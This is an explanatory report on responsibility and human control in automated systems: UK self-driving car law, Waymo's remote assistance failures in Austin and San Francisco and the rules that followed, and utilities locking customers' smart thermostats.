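|---|---|---|---|
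| 17:40:00 | She drives onto the motorway. | She answers for her driving. | She is liable for harm she causes carelessly, and her insurer pays. |
| 17:45:00 | She switches on the feature and starts a film on the car's screen. | She has immunity for the way the car drives. | The insurer pays for harm the car causes and can claim against the company. |
| 18:02:00 | The car passes a camera at 60 mph in a temporary 50 mph limit. | She commits no offence. The regulator can penalise the company. | Nobody has suffered any harm. |
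| 18:10:00 | The car detects roadworks and issues a transition demand. She is rummaging in a bag and ignores it. | She still has immunity. The car must keep driving safely and legally. | The position is the same as at 17:45. |
| 18:10:10 | The ten seconds end and the car issues a second alert. She does not take over. | Her immunity ends for what happens next, unless the car fails to deal safely with her inaction. | The insurer still pays other victims. |
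| 18:10:16 | The car and a motorcycle collide. | This depends on what the car did. | The motorcyclist claims from her insurer. |

The car covers about 313 metres during the ten seconds. If it had hit the motorcycle in that time, she would have had immunity even though she was ignoring the demand. If she had been asleep, a prosecutor could argue that she was in no position to take control and so was not a user-in-charge.

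After the ten seconds, the car must deal safely with her failure to respond, normally by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Suppose first that it does this correctly, slowing steadily in its lane with its hazard lights on, and the motorcyclist runs into the back of it. She has lost her immunity, but that does not make her guilty. The Act treats her as the driver but does not attribute to her any movement of the car that she did not cause. A prosecutor would still have to prove an offence such as careless driving, probably by arguing that a careful and competent driver would have taken over. If she had suffered a sudden stroke, the general criminal law would probably excuse her.

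If the car swerves into the next lane and hits the motorcycle, this may breach the requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive user. In that case, her immunity applies after all. She has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The regulator can penalise the company and suspend the authorisation.

The same insurer would probably compensate the motorcyclist in both versions. Lawyers might dispute whether the car was still "driving itself" after the ten seconds ended. If it was not, the motorcyclist would have to prove that she was careless, but her insurer would cover that claim too. A court could reduce the payment if the motorcyclist was partly at fault. The insurer's claim against the company is much stronger if the car swerved than if it stopped as its designers intended.

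The insured person may find it harder to recover compensation for her own injuries. The 2018 Act covers her as well as other victims, but a court can reduce her compensation if she was careless. A policy can also exclude her claim if the accident happened because she had not installed a software update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

### Disputes about the handover

Elish criticizes autopilot certification for leaving only the person to blame when a handover fails. This criticism partly applies to the Act. The company remains answerable if the car deals badly with a user who doesn't respond, but if the car meets its requirements and someone is still hurt, the user may be the only person a prosecutor can charge.

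A transition period of ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time in the experiments described earlier, but someone who has watched a film for half an hour may need longer to understand the traffic around them. But the car has to drive safely until the period ends, so a company can promise 30 seconds only where the car can detect a problem that far ahead. The Department for Transport asked in its call for evidence whether to set a minimum period, and whether the transition demand should vary with the situation or the user. The draft principles in its *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* do not settle this, and leave the handover to other parts of the framework.

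Disability groups have raised a related objection. About 11 million people in the UK have hearing loss, which does not prevent them from driving but could cause them to miss a spoken warning or a chime. The Law Commissions recommended that transition demands also include a signal users can feel. The Act partly meets the objection by requiring regulations to aim to make the demand perceptible to anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge, with particular regard to disabled people.

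It is less clear what will happen to drivers who use hand controls or drive from a wheelchair, because they may need more time or a different way to take over. The Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee, which advises the government, wanted the self-driving entity to remain responsible for the safety of such adaptations, even if another firm installs them. This would keep disabled drivers from being caught between two companies blaming each other, but it would also make the self-driving entity responsible for another firm's work.

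Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to vehicle data as one of the most significant issues for insurers, because they need to know whether the person or the system was in control. The user needs the same data because, to rely on the immunity in court, she normally has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. In the journey above, her legal position changes at 18:10:10, so a clock that is wrong by a few seconds could change the result.

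International rules require the car's recorder to store the date and time of each transition demand, but not the car's location. The Law Commissions recommended recording the location as well, which 67 of 85 respondents supported. They also recommended a legal duty on companies to give insurers the data they need to settle claims fairly. The Act allows ministers to impose both requirements through regulations. The commissions warned that existing systems might not detect a collision with a pedestrian, so a record of the handover may not be enough.

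### Limits on marketing

The Act also restricts what companies may call their cars, because a driver who believes an assisted car can drive itself may stop supervising it. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) reserves eight terms for vehicles the government has authorised or listed as able to drive themselves. The terms include "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and "drive itself". A company can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because "autonomous" there describes one feature and not the whole car.

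A second offence covers any other marketing likely to make people think an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. The maximum penalty for either offence is two years in prison, a fine or both. The restrictions on the eight terms take effect on 7 January 2027, according to *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026), a guide for advertisers by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" contains one of the reserved terms, so Tesla would take a risk by using it to promote an unauthorised car in Britain, even with the qualification in brackets. "Autopilot" is not on the list, so a prosecutor would have to show that it was likely to confuse people. Tesla's 2016 video, with its caption about the person in the driver's seat, would be much easier to prosecute.

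### What was running in late 2026

Uber and the British software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. The driver must be ready to intervene and stays legally responsible throughout the journey. The driver's legal position is therefore closer to McGee's than to that of a user-in-charge, although these drivers are trained and paid to supervise.

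The government brought the Act's passenger permit scheme into force on 15 May 2026, creating a route to services without a driver. By early September, no operator in London had completed the first stage. Two companies hoped to start in 2027. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was planning to open its service to the public, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. Freenow was testing about 24 vehicles made by the Chinese company Baidu in the borough of Brent, as Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reports.

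The government grants these permits, but it needs TfL's consent for services in London. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee argued that this gives the city too little control, and that TfL should have the power to license the services itself. The committee also found that the vehicles on trial were not accessible to wheelchair users and that nobody would be on board to help older or disabled passengers. It doubted that safety results from American cities would hold in London.

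techUK, whose members include companies developing the vehicles, replied that the committee had given too little weight to the existing safeguards and that local consent should follow the national framework. It agreed that companies should design the services together with disabled people. It also cited a figure that human error contributes to 88% of road accidents. That figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how much of it the vehicles would achieve, because software makes errors of its own.

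Most of the regulations for private cars were not yet in place. The government had not finished the safety statement, and techUK expected the remaining consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year. That left the length of the transition period and insurers' access to data undecided.

### Three other ways to divide the duties

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets technical requirements for cars that keep their lane and control their speed on motorways without supervision. Its first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car must give the person at least ten seconds to take over, with visible and audible warnings, and stop safely if they do not respond.

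The regulation describes what the car must be able to do but leaves liability to each country. In late 2025, the Department for Transport described a broader draft UN regulation on automated driving that set no minimum transition period. Each manufacturer would have to justify its own figure. This would suit cars that differ in how early they detect problems, but it would give the manufacturer more influence over when responsibility passes to the user.

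Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Its law requires a "technical supervisor", who must be a human being rather than a company. When the vehicle cannot continue by itself, the supervisor can approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor can also deactivate the vehicle, but does not have to watch it continuously. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that someone carries out these duties and must have insurance that covers the supervisor.

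Naming an individual makes it clear who has to act, but it also makes that person an obvious candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone. A British operator's licence places the duty on an organisation, which can hire more staff or withdraw its vehicles.

German law also requires more of the person in the driving seat while a car drives itself. That person must take over when the car issues a transition demand, and when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer cope. The Law Commissions considered this approach but decided that users should not have to respond without a transition demand. Their rule is easier for users to follow, because someone who is allowed to watch a film cannot be expected to notice what is obvious outside. But it relies more on the car to detect every situation it cannot handle.

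The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers compensation for defective products of all kinds, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the older rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within the "manufacturer's control", which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If a car is sound when it leaves the factory in 2027 and an update in 2029 makes it brake too late, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the car was sound in 2027.

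The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still contains the older defence. It is also unclear how far the law there covers software supplied on its own. The Law Commissions recommended a review of product liability but did not think automated vehicles had to wait for it, because the insurer would pay the victim first. After a faulty update, the insurer would then find it harder to recover its money in Britain than under the directive.

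## Waymo's remote assistance: a driverless car asks a person for help

Nobody on board a driverless taxi can take over, so its operator employs people who help the car remotely. Britain plans to license the companies that oversee such vehicles. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, and companies there have largely written their own rules.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan. The worker gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Three weeks earlier, a power cut in San Francisco had caused so many requests for help that Waymo's staff fell behind, and cars stood still in the road.

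### How a request for help works

In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) likens remote assistance at Aurora, a driverless lorry operator, to the support that dispatchers give human drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because those dispatchers monitor a flight for its whole duration. Waymo's remote workers, called agents, wait in a pool until a car sends a request, rather than watching particular cars.

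Waymo described the process in a letter to the US senator Edward Markey in February 2026:

1. The car's software meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this even when it could carry on with confidence.
2. Another program assigns the question to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the situation and answers. Simple requests include checking whether the cabin is empty or clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle.
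4. The car's software uses the advice or rejects it, and the agent returns to the pool.

This takes seconds on average, and the car's software stays in control in the meantime. Waymo says in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before an agent answers.

The companies differ in what they show their workers. Zoox, a robotaxi company, shows its workers what the car's sensors detect and the software's planned next move. Motional's workers see through the exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin. They can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

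In an example from Waymo, an agent proposed a route, but the car's software waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent suggested merging again, and the car did so.

A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, the police and towing. Agents also help after a crash. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

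In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent, though some vehicles will have been parked or charging. The median one-way delay between car and agent was about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 25 mph, a car travels 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250. If the agent then needs five seconds to look and answer, the car travels another 56 metres. The agent therefore adds much more delay than the network, and remote assistance suits only problems that can wait. Waymo agrees that it is not meant for avoiding collisions, which the car must do itself.

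### Remote driving as a last resort

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, allows remote driving. Tesla's reply to Markey describes it as a last resort, used mainly to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The remote worker can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot then drive it faster than 10 mph. Workers can also move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination or restart its systems.

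The low speed limit reduces the danger from delay. During a delay of 300 milliseconds, which some research suggests is enough to make remote driving dangerous, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8 metres at 60 mph. Tesla did not disclose its delay.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but the company has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. The tool comes close to remote driving because the agent starts a movement that the software had not begun.

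### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Waymo's cars began to break this rule more often in autumn 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025. This was the first cause Waymo identified, and it did not involve the company's remote agents. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to clear the way.

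Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and reported the recall in December. Because Waymo owned all the cars, it could install the correction without asking other owners to do so, just as it had been able to spread the fault to the whole fleet.

The incident on 12 January happened after this update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs it largely from video. At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, a road with two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on its side, were extended. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first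 vehicle to stop.

Three other cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a question to an agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the agent answered, a fourth car drove past. The agent replied "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

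The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. The picture may have been poor, or the agent may have looked too briefly or concluded that the signals were off because other cars were driving past. Waymo measures how quickly and accurately its agents handle requests, and measuring speed could encourage them to rush.

### Can the car reject bad advice?

All seven companies that wrote to Markey said that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. In Waymo's letter, this mainly concerns the paths that agents suggest. If the sensors detect a cyclist in a suggested path, the software has good information of its own and can refuse the suggestion.

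In Austin, the software requested a different type of help. It needed a fact about the bus, and the wrong answer removed the car's reason to wait. Such advice can be bad even when no obstacle is in the way. A car can reject the answer only if its software has enough evidence against it, but the software may have requested help because its evidence was weak.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are active at 60%, and agents are wrong 1% of the time, whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the probability becomes:

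(0.60 × 0.01) ÷ (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

If the software had started at 95%, the result would be:

(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

In the second case the car should stay where it is, because waiting does little harm and driving past a loading bus could kill a child. Even 1.5% may be too high for that reason. The software could ask a second agent before moving. If the two agents' mistakes were independent, two answers of "No" would reduce the 1.5% to about 0.015%. But two people looking at the same unclear picture could easily make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller.

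The preliminary report does not give the software's own estimate, so it is unclear whether the car overrode good evidence of its own or had little evidence. Either way, the car was able to reject the advice, and this did not prevent the error.

This also complicates Waymo's distinction between advice and control. The agent could not steer or brake, but one word from the agent set the stationary car moving. In the HAVEit researchers' terms, the agent had some control because they influenced the situation.

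The agent is also an obvious candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone. Waymo says that an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before returning to work. That is reasonable if the agent was careless. But Waymo wrote the question, chose how much weight the software gives the answer, and decided that one agent's answer was enough, so tracing responsibility for the mistake leads to the company too.

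### Who could take the cars off the road

In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January Austin had documented 23 incidents, some of them after the recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. Atlanta had also asked Waymo not to offer rides when children were travelling to and from school. The districts could film the cars and report them to the police, but had no authority to keep them off the road.

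In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, asks whether a company should make this decision alone. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or kept the cars away from bus stops. He argues that a person who broke the same rule dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, and suggests a points system that would force a fleet to stand down, or to avoid certain situations, after repeated violations.

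Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and notes that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. That comparison is weak because human drivers also meet far more buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a school bus for both groups, measured the same way.

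The NTSB cannot compel companies to act. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, note that companies usually adopt its recommendations. But Koopman says some bodies, including the regulator NHTSA, have not responded satisfactorily to its recommendations on automated vehicles. When the NTSB opened its Austin investigation in January 2026, it expected the work to take 12 to 14 months. It later looked into another incident, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. By autumn it had not published a probable cause for any of the incidents.

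NHTSA can press a company to recall its vehicles. On 9 November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car receives a citation only if someone records the violation and police act on it.

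### What Senator Markey's office found

Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote workers. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out the results. The table combines them with the companies' letters:

| Company | Where the remote workers are | Usual one-way delay | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
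| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms, or 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | Only the worst case, 333 ms | No |

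No company would disclose how often its workers intervene. Waymo called the number of requests a trade secret and argued that it is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, since the software resolves most requests itself. Waymo also said that requests per mile had fallen. May Mobility said that companies count interventions differently, so comparing their figures could be misleading.

These are fair objections to ranking companies by a single number, but weaker reasons to withhold everything, because each company could state what it counts and report separately how often an answer changed what the vehicle did. Motional came closest to this when it said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. However, that share could fall even if its total number of remote interactions rose.

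Waymo was the only company with workers abroad. About half of its agents were in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence. Markey's office objects that these agents have not passed an American driving test and that distance adds delay. Waymo answers that it trains them in local road rules and that the route through the network matters more than distance. Its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay.

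The licence objection is stronger than the delay objection, because an agent may have to recognise a rule as well as an object. An extra 100 milliseconds makes little difference when the whole exchange takes seconds. The Austin incident does not support either objection well. The report includes questions about whether that agent held a US licence and whether delay contributed, but the agent was in Michigan, where the usual delay is shorter.

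Markey's office also argues that cars which pull over when they lose their connection must depend on remote help. The companies reply that pulling over shows the opposite, since the car reaches safety by itself. Both can be right, because a car may need no help to stop safely but still need help to get moving again. If it stops in a traffic lane, though, the wait burdens other people.

### The San Francisco blackout

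On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

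The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation arrived at once, agents fell behind, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars pull over and park so it could bring them back in stages.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. That is about half the size of Waymo's national fleet two months later, so the figure may count some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

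In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith questions whether a car that behaves like this is at SAE Level 4, the level Waymo claims. A Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith argues that Level 3 may better describe a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, because it relies on a person to continue.

Before Waymo had explained the backlog, Smith considered the possibility that the cars were not accepting the agents' advice, which would have been the opposite of the failure in Austin. Making the software more likely to reject advice reduces the risk that a car drives past a school bus because of a wrong answer, but increases the risk that it stays put when the advice is right.

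### A queue for 70 agents

A simple calculation shows how a fleet can seize up even though every car and every agent is working as intended. Only the 70 agents come from Waymo, which gave that figure two months after the blackout. The other numbers are assumptions. Suppose all 70 are available to San Francisco and each request takes 30 seconds:

70 agents × 2 requests a minute = 140 requests a minute

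Suppose also that 800 cars are on the road and that each drives for two minutes before it stops and asks for help. Every moving car then produces half a request a minute. The number of moving cars settles where they produce exactly as many requests as the agents can answer:

140 ÷ 0.5 = 280 cars moving

800 − 280 = 520 cars stopped

Agents are helping 70 of the stopped cars, and the other 450 wait an average of 450 ÷ 140, or about 3.2 minutes. On a normal day, if each car drove for 20 minutes between requests, the fleet would make only about 39 requests a minute, with almost no queue. Under these assumptions, long queues form when cars ask for help more often than about once every five minutes of driving.

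The same calculation can compare possible remedies:

| Change | Cars moving | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 520 |
| Agents answer in 15 seconds | 560 | 240 |
| Cars drive four minutes between requests | 560 | 240 |
| 160 agents are on duty | 640 | 160 |
| Only 350 cars are on the road | 280 | 70 |

The last row shows that taking 450 cars off the road would not reduce the number moving, because those cars were only adding to the queue. This is a good argument for withdrawing cars early. Zoox says it monitors how busy its workers are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Waymo's main remedy, which corresponds to the third row, has been to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer checks. That reduces the queue but removes a precaution, so its safety depends on how often the agents had been catching real mistakes.

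A real queue could be shorter, because Waymo's software resolves many requests without an agent, or longer, because the agents also serve other cities and requests tend to arrive in bursts. Smith noticed that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, and an agent's answer can't help a blocked car until the car in front has moved. He suspects that companies often manage such queues badly, for example by treating each car separately when freeing one particular car would release several more.

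### What passengers and emergency crews can do

A robotaxi passenger can choose the destination, ask the car to pull over, and talk to the company's staff, but has no say in how the car drives. The car in Austin was empty, but even a passenger who could see the flashing lights would have had no part in answering the question, because Waymo's software sends such questions to an agent.

Passengers may also be unable to respond. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke when firefighters opened the door. A taxi driver could have turned round and woken him, but a remote worker can only speak through the car and may be unable to tell a sleeping passenger from an unconscious one.

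Police officers and firefighters can reach a stranded car, and Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its vehicles. During the blackout, emergency workers moved at least two cars. They were able and allowed to do this, but they had to leave other duties. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials said that clearing these cars was not their job, and Waymo accepted that it relied too much on emergency crews. Smith argues that these crews are in effect subsidising the industry.

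Calling the company was not always quicker. City officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case, and the company said the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline for emergency workers. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had for each car in operation, or when it would have more capacity.

### New rules for emergencies

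On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles that it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". It told them to prioritize fixing this and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not deal with significant safety problems.

California had tightened its rules a week earlier. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises them. A company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds and fit each car with a two-way voice device so that an officer beside the car can talk to a remote worker. When officials send an electronic message closing off an area, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Officials therefore have some authority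 over where the cars go, but they depend on the company to carry out the instruction.

Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, goes further. Most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028:

- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence that is valid in California.
- Companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions at once.
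- They must send a local technician immediately when a car is stuck in traffic or blocks an emergency route, or when emergency officials ask for one. The technician must be able to drive or tow the car away.
- If a whole fleet fails, they must tell the local authorities where the cars are and what condition they are in.
- If a car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, a city or county can seek a penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle.

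The technicians address the clearest problem in San Francisco by making the company responsible for moving its own cars. The penalty is a weaker incentive, because the 40-minute delay to the ambulance would have triggered it but a 25-minute delay, which could also be fatal, would not.

Two of the other provisions may have less effect than they appear to. The rule on location and licences applies to remote drivers, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines could be exempt if the law treats them purely as advisers. The provision on communications capacity does not ensure that a company has enough staff. In the example above, a company could have a perfect connection to all 520 stopped cars but only 70 people to answer them.

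Companies will also have to give California's Department of Motor Vehicles quarterly records of crashes, stranded cars, obstructions and technicians' response times, and the department will publish a summary for each company. Holland & Knight does not list the number of requests for remote assistance among these records. If the law does not require companies to report that number, the public still won't know how often cars needed a person's help to keep going.

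## Utility control of home thermostats: when the user cannot override

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures around Denver above 90°F (32°C), about 22,000 customers of Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, could not adjust the thermostats in their own homes. Xcel had changed the settings on the internet-connected devices and locked them. The customers had accepted payment to let Xcel adjust their thermostats, but they had always been able to cancel an adjustment before.

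### How a utility changes the temperature in a home

Xcel's programme, AC Rewards, is a form of demand response, in which a utility uses prices or payments to get customers to use less electricity when it is scarce. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains why utilities want this. Supply and demand on a power grid must always match, and excess demand can damage equipment and cause long blackouts. A utility can keep extra power stations for the few hottest days or reduce demand on those days. In an emergency it can also impose rolling blackouts, cutting off one area after another for a short time.

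A typical thermostat programme works like this:

1. The utility expects a shortage and notifies a contractor or the thermostat's manufacturer.
2. That company's servers send a new target temperature to every enrolled thermostat.
3. Each thermostat raises its target by a few degrees, so the air conditioner runs less.
4. A resident who is too hot can usually cancel the change on the thermostat or in an app.
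5. After a few hours the thermostat returns to its earlier setting. The household receives a credit on its bill for taking part.

This is traded control, and its terms vary between utilities. In its *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ*, Seattle City Light limits temperature changes to 1 to 3 degrees Fahrenheit and promises never to override a customer's decision to opt out. The contractor EnergyHub's terms for another programme also let residents override at any time, but allow the utility to act without notice in an emergency. Notice and override are therefore separate protections, and Xcel's customers lost both on the same afternoon.

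### The lock in Colorado

The immediate cause was the sudden failure of Comanche 3, a 750-megawatt coal-fired unit in Pueblo, during hot weather. Xcel had adjusted thermostats 35 times in the programme's six years and had let households override the change each time, according to Colorado Public Radio (2022). A regional vice president said the plant had failed too quickly for the company to warn customers. That explains the lack of warning but not why Xcel locked the thermostats, since leaving the override in place would have taken no extra time.

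Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), with a message about an "energy emergency". Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* also says that some customers reported on social media indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Those reports are hard to check but plausible, because an air conditioner can fail to reach its target on a very hot day.

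Xcel paid customers $100 for joining and $25 a year after that. The programme averaged about six events a year, so the annual credit came to roughly $4 an event. In South Dakota, where the sign-up credit was $75, Xcel told the regulator in *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019) that it would take the credit back from anyone who left within 12 months.

Customers had some warning that their thermostats could be locked. The programme's web page, which TheBlaze quoted at the time, said that on rare occasions "system emergencies may cause a control event that cannot be overridden". The preceding sentences said customers could opt out of events at any time and described the programme as a way to manage demand on the hottest days. Colorado Public Radio noted that the page did not mention equipment failures.

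Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out. Another customer, Thomas Nunley, told Denver7 that he had never joined the programme or received a payment from it, and that Xcel had not called him back after more than a week. Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley paid $99 for a repair visit and learned that her air conditioner was working. She was not in AC Rewards, but a decade earlier she had joined an older Xcel programme that switches air conditioners off and on.

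### How the utility and the regulator responded

Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, defended the lock. He pointed out that customers had chosen to join the programme and said that their brief discomfort helped everybody. A week later he agreed that the company should communicate better, and warned that it might use the programme more often if the heat continued.

That December, Xcel reached a settlement on its 2023 programmes with several parties, including the staff of Colorado's utilities regulator and the state's consumer advocate. The demand response section of Xcel Energy's *Comprehensive Settlement Agreement* (2022) sets no conditions for locking thermostats, but it commits Xcel to seeking proposals for "pay-for-performance" programmes, which pay households according to how much they reduce their use at the peak. A household in such a programme could override a change but would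 earn less.

By August 2026, Xcel Energy was promising on its enrolment page that customers could "opt out of any event, any time". The page is not a contract, however, and in 2022 Xcel had made much the same promise there next to its exception for emergencies.

In August 2025, when Colorado again had very hot weather and a power plant outage, Xcel Energy (2025) publicly asked customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher between 3 p.m. and 10 p.m. That is close to the temperature at which it had locked Talarico's thermostat in 2022. An appeal like this leaves the decision with each household, but the utility cannot know in advance how many will comply, and the effect can be unclear even afterwards. Three large Texas utilities told The Texas Tribune that they could not say how much electricity use fell during such appeals (*ERCOT’s pleas for power conservation raise concerns*, 2023).

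### Texas: a right to override that came too late

A family in Deer Park, Texas, had a similar complaint a year before the Colorado lock. On the afternoon of 16 June 2021, Brandon English's wife and daughters, including a three-month-old baby, turned down the thermostat and took a nap. They woke sweating in a house that had reached 78°F. AppleInsider's *Texas homes heat up as power companies alter smart thermostats* reports that his wife received an alert only later.

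The thermostat was enrolled in Smart Savers Texas, a programme run by EnergyHub. The local utility, CenterPoint Energy, told KPRC that the remote change was one of two tests it carries out each year and ran from 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. (*Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely*, 2021). The change had looked like a response to the electricity shortage because the state's grid operator had asked Texans to save power that week. A similar EnergyHub offer in Texas entered customers in a $5,000 sweepstakes if they allowed changes of up to 4 degrees for one to four hours, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

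PolitiFact found it misleading to present such cases as utilities seizing control of people's homes, as some commentators had done. Austin's utility, for example, could control only thermostats that customers had enrolled, about 33,000 of 478,000 households, and a customer could cancel a change by resetting the temperature.

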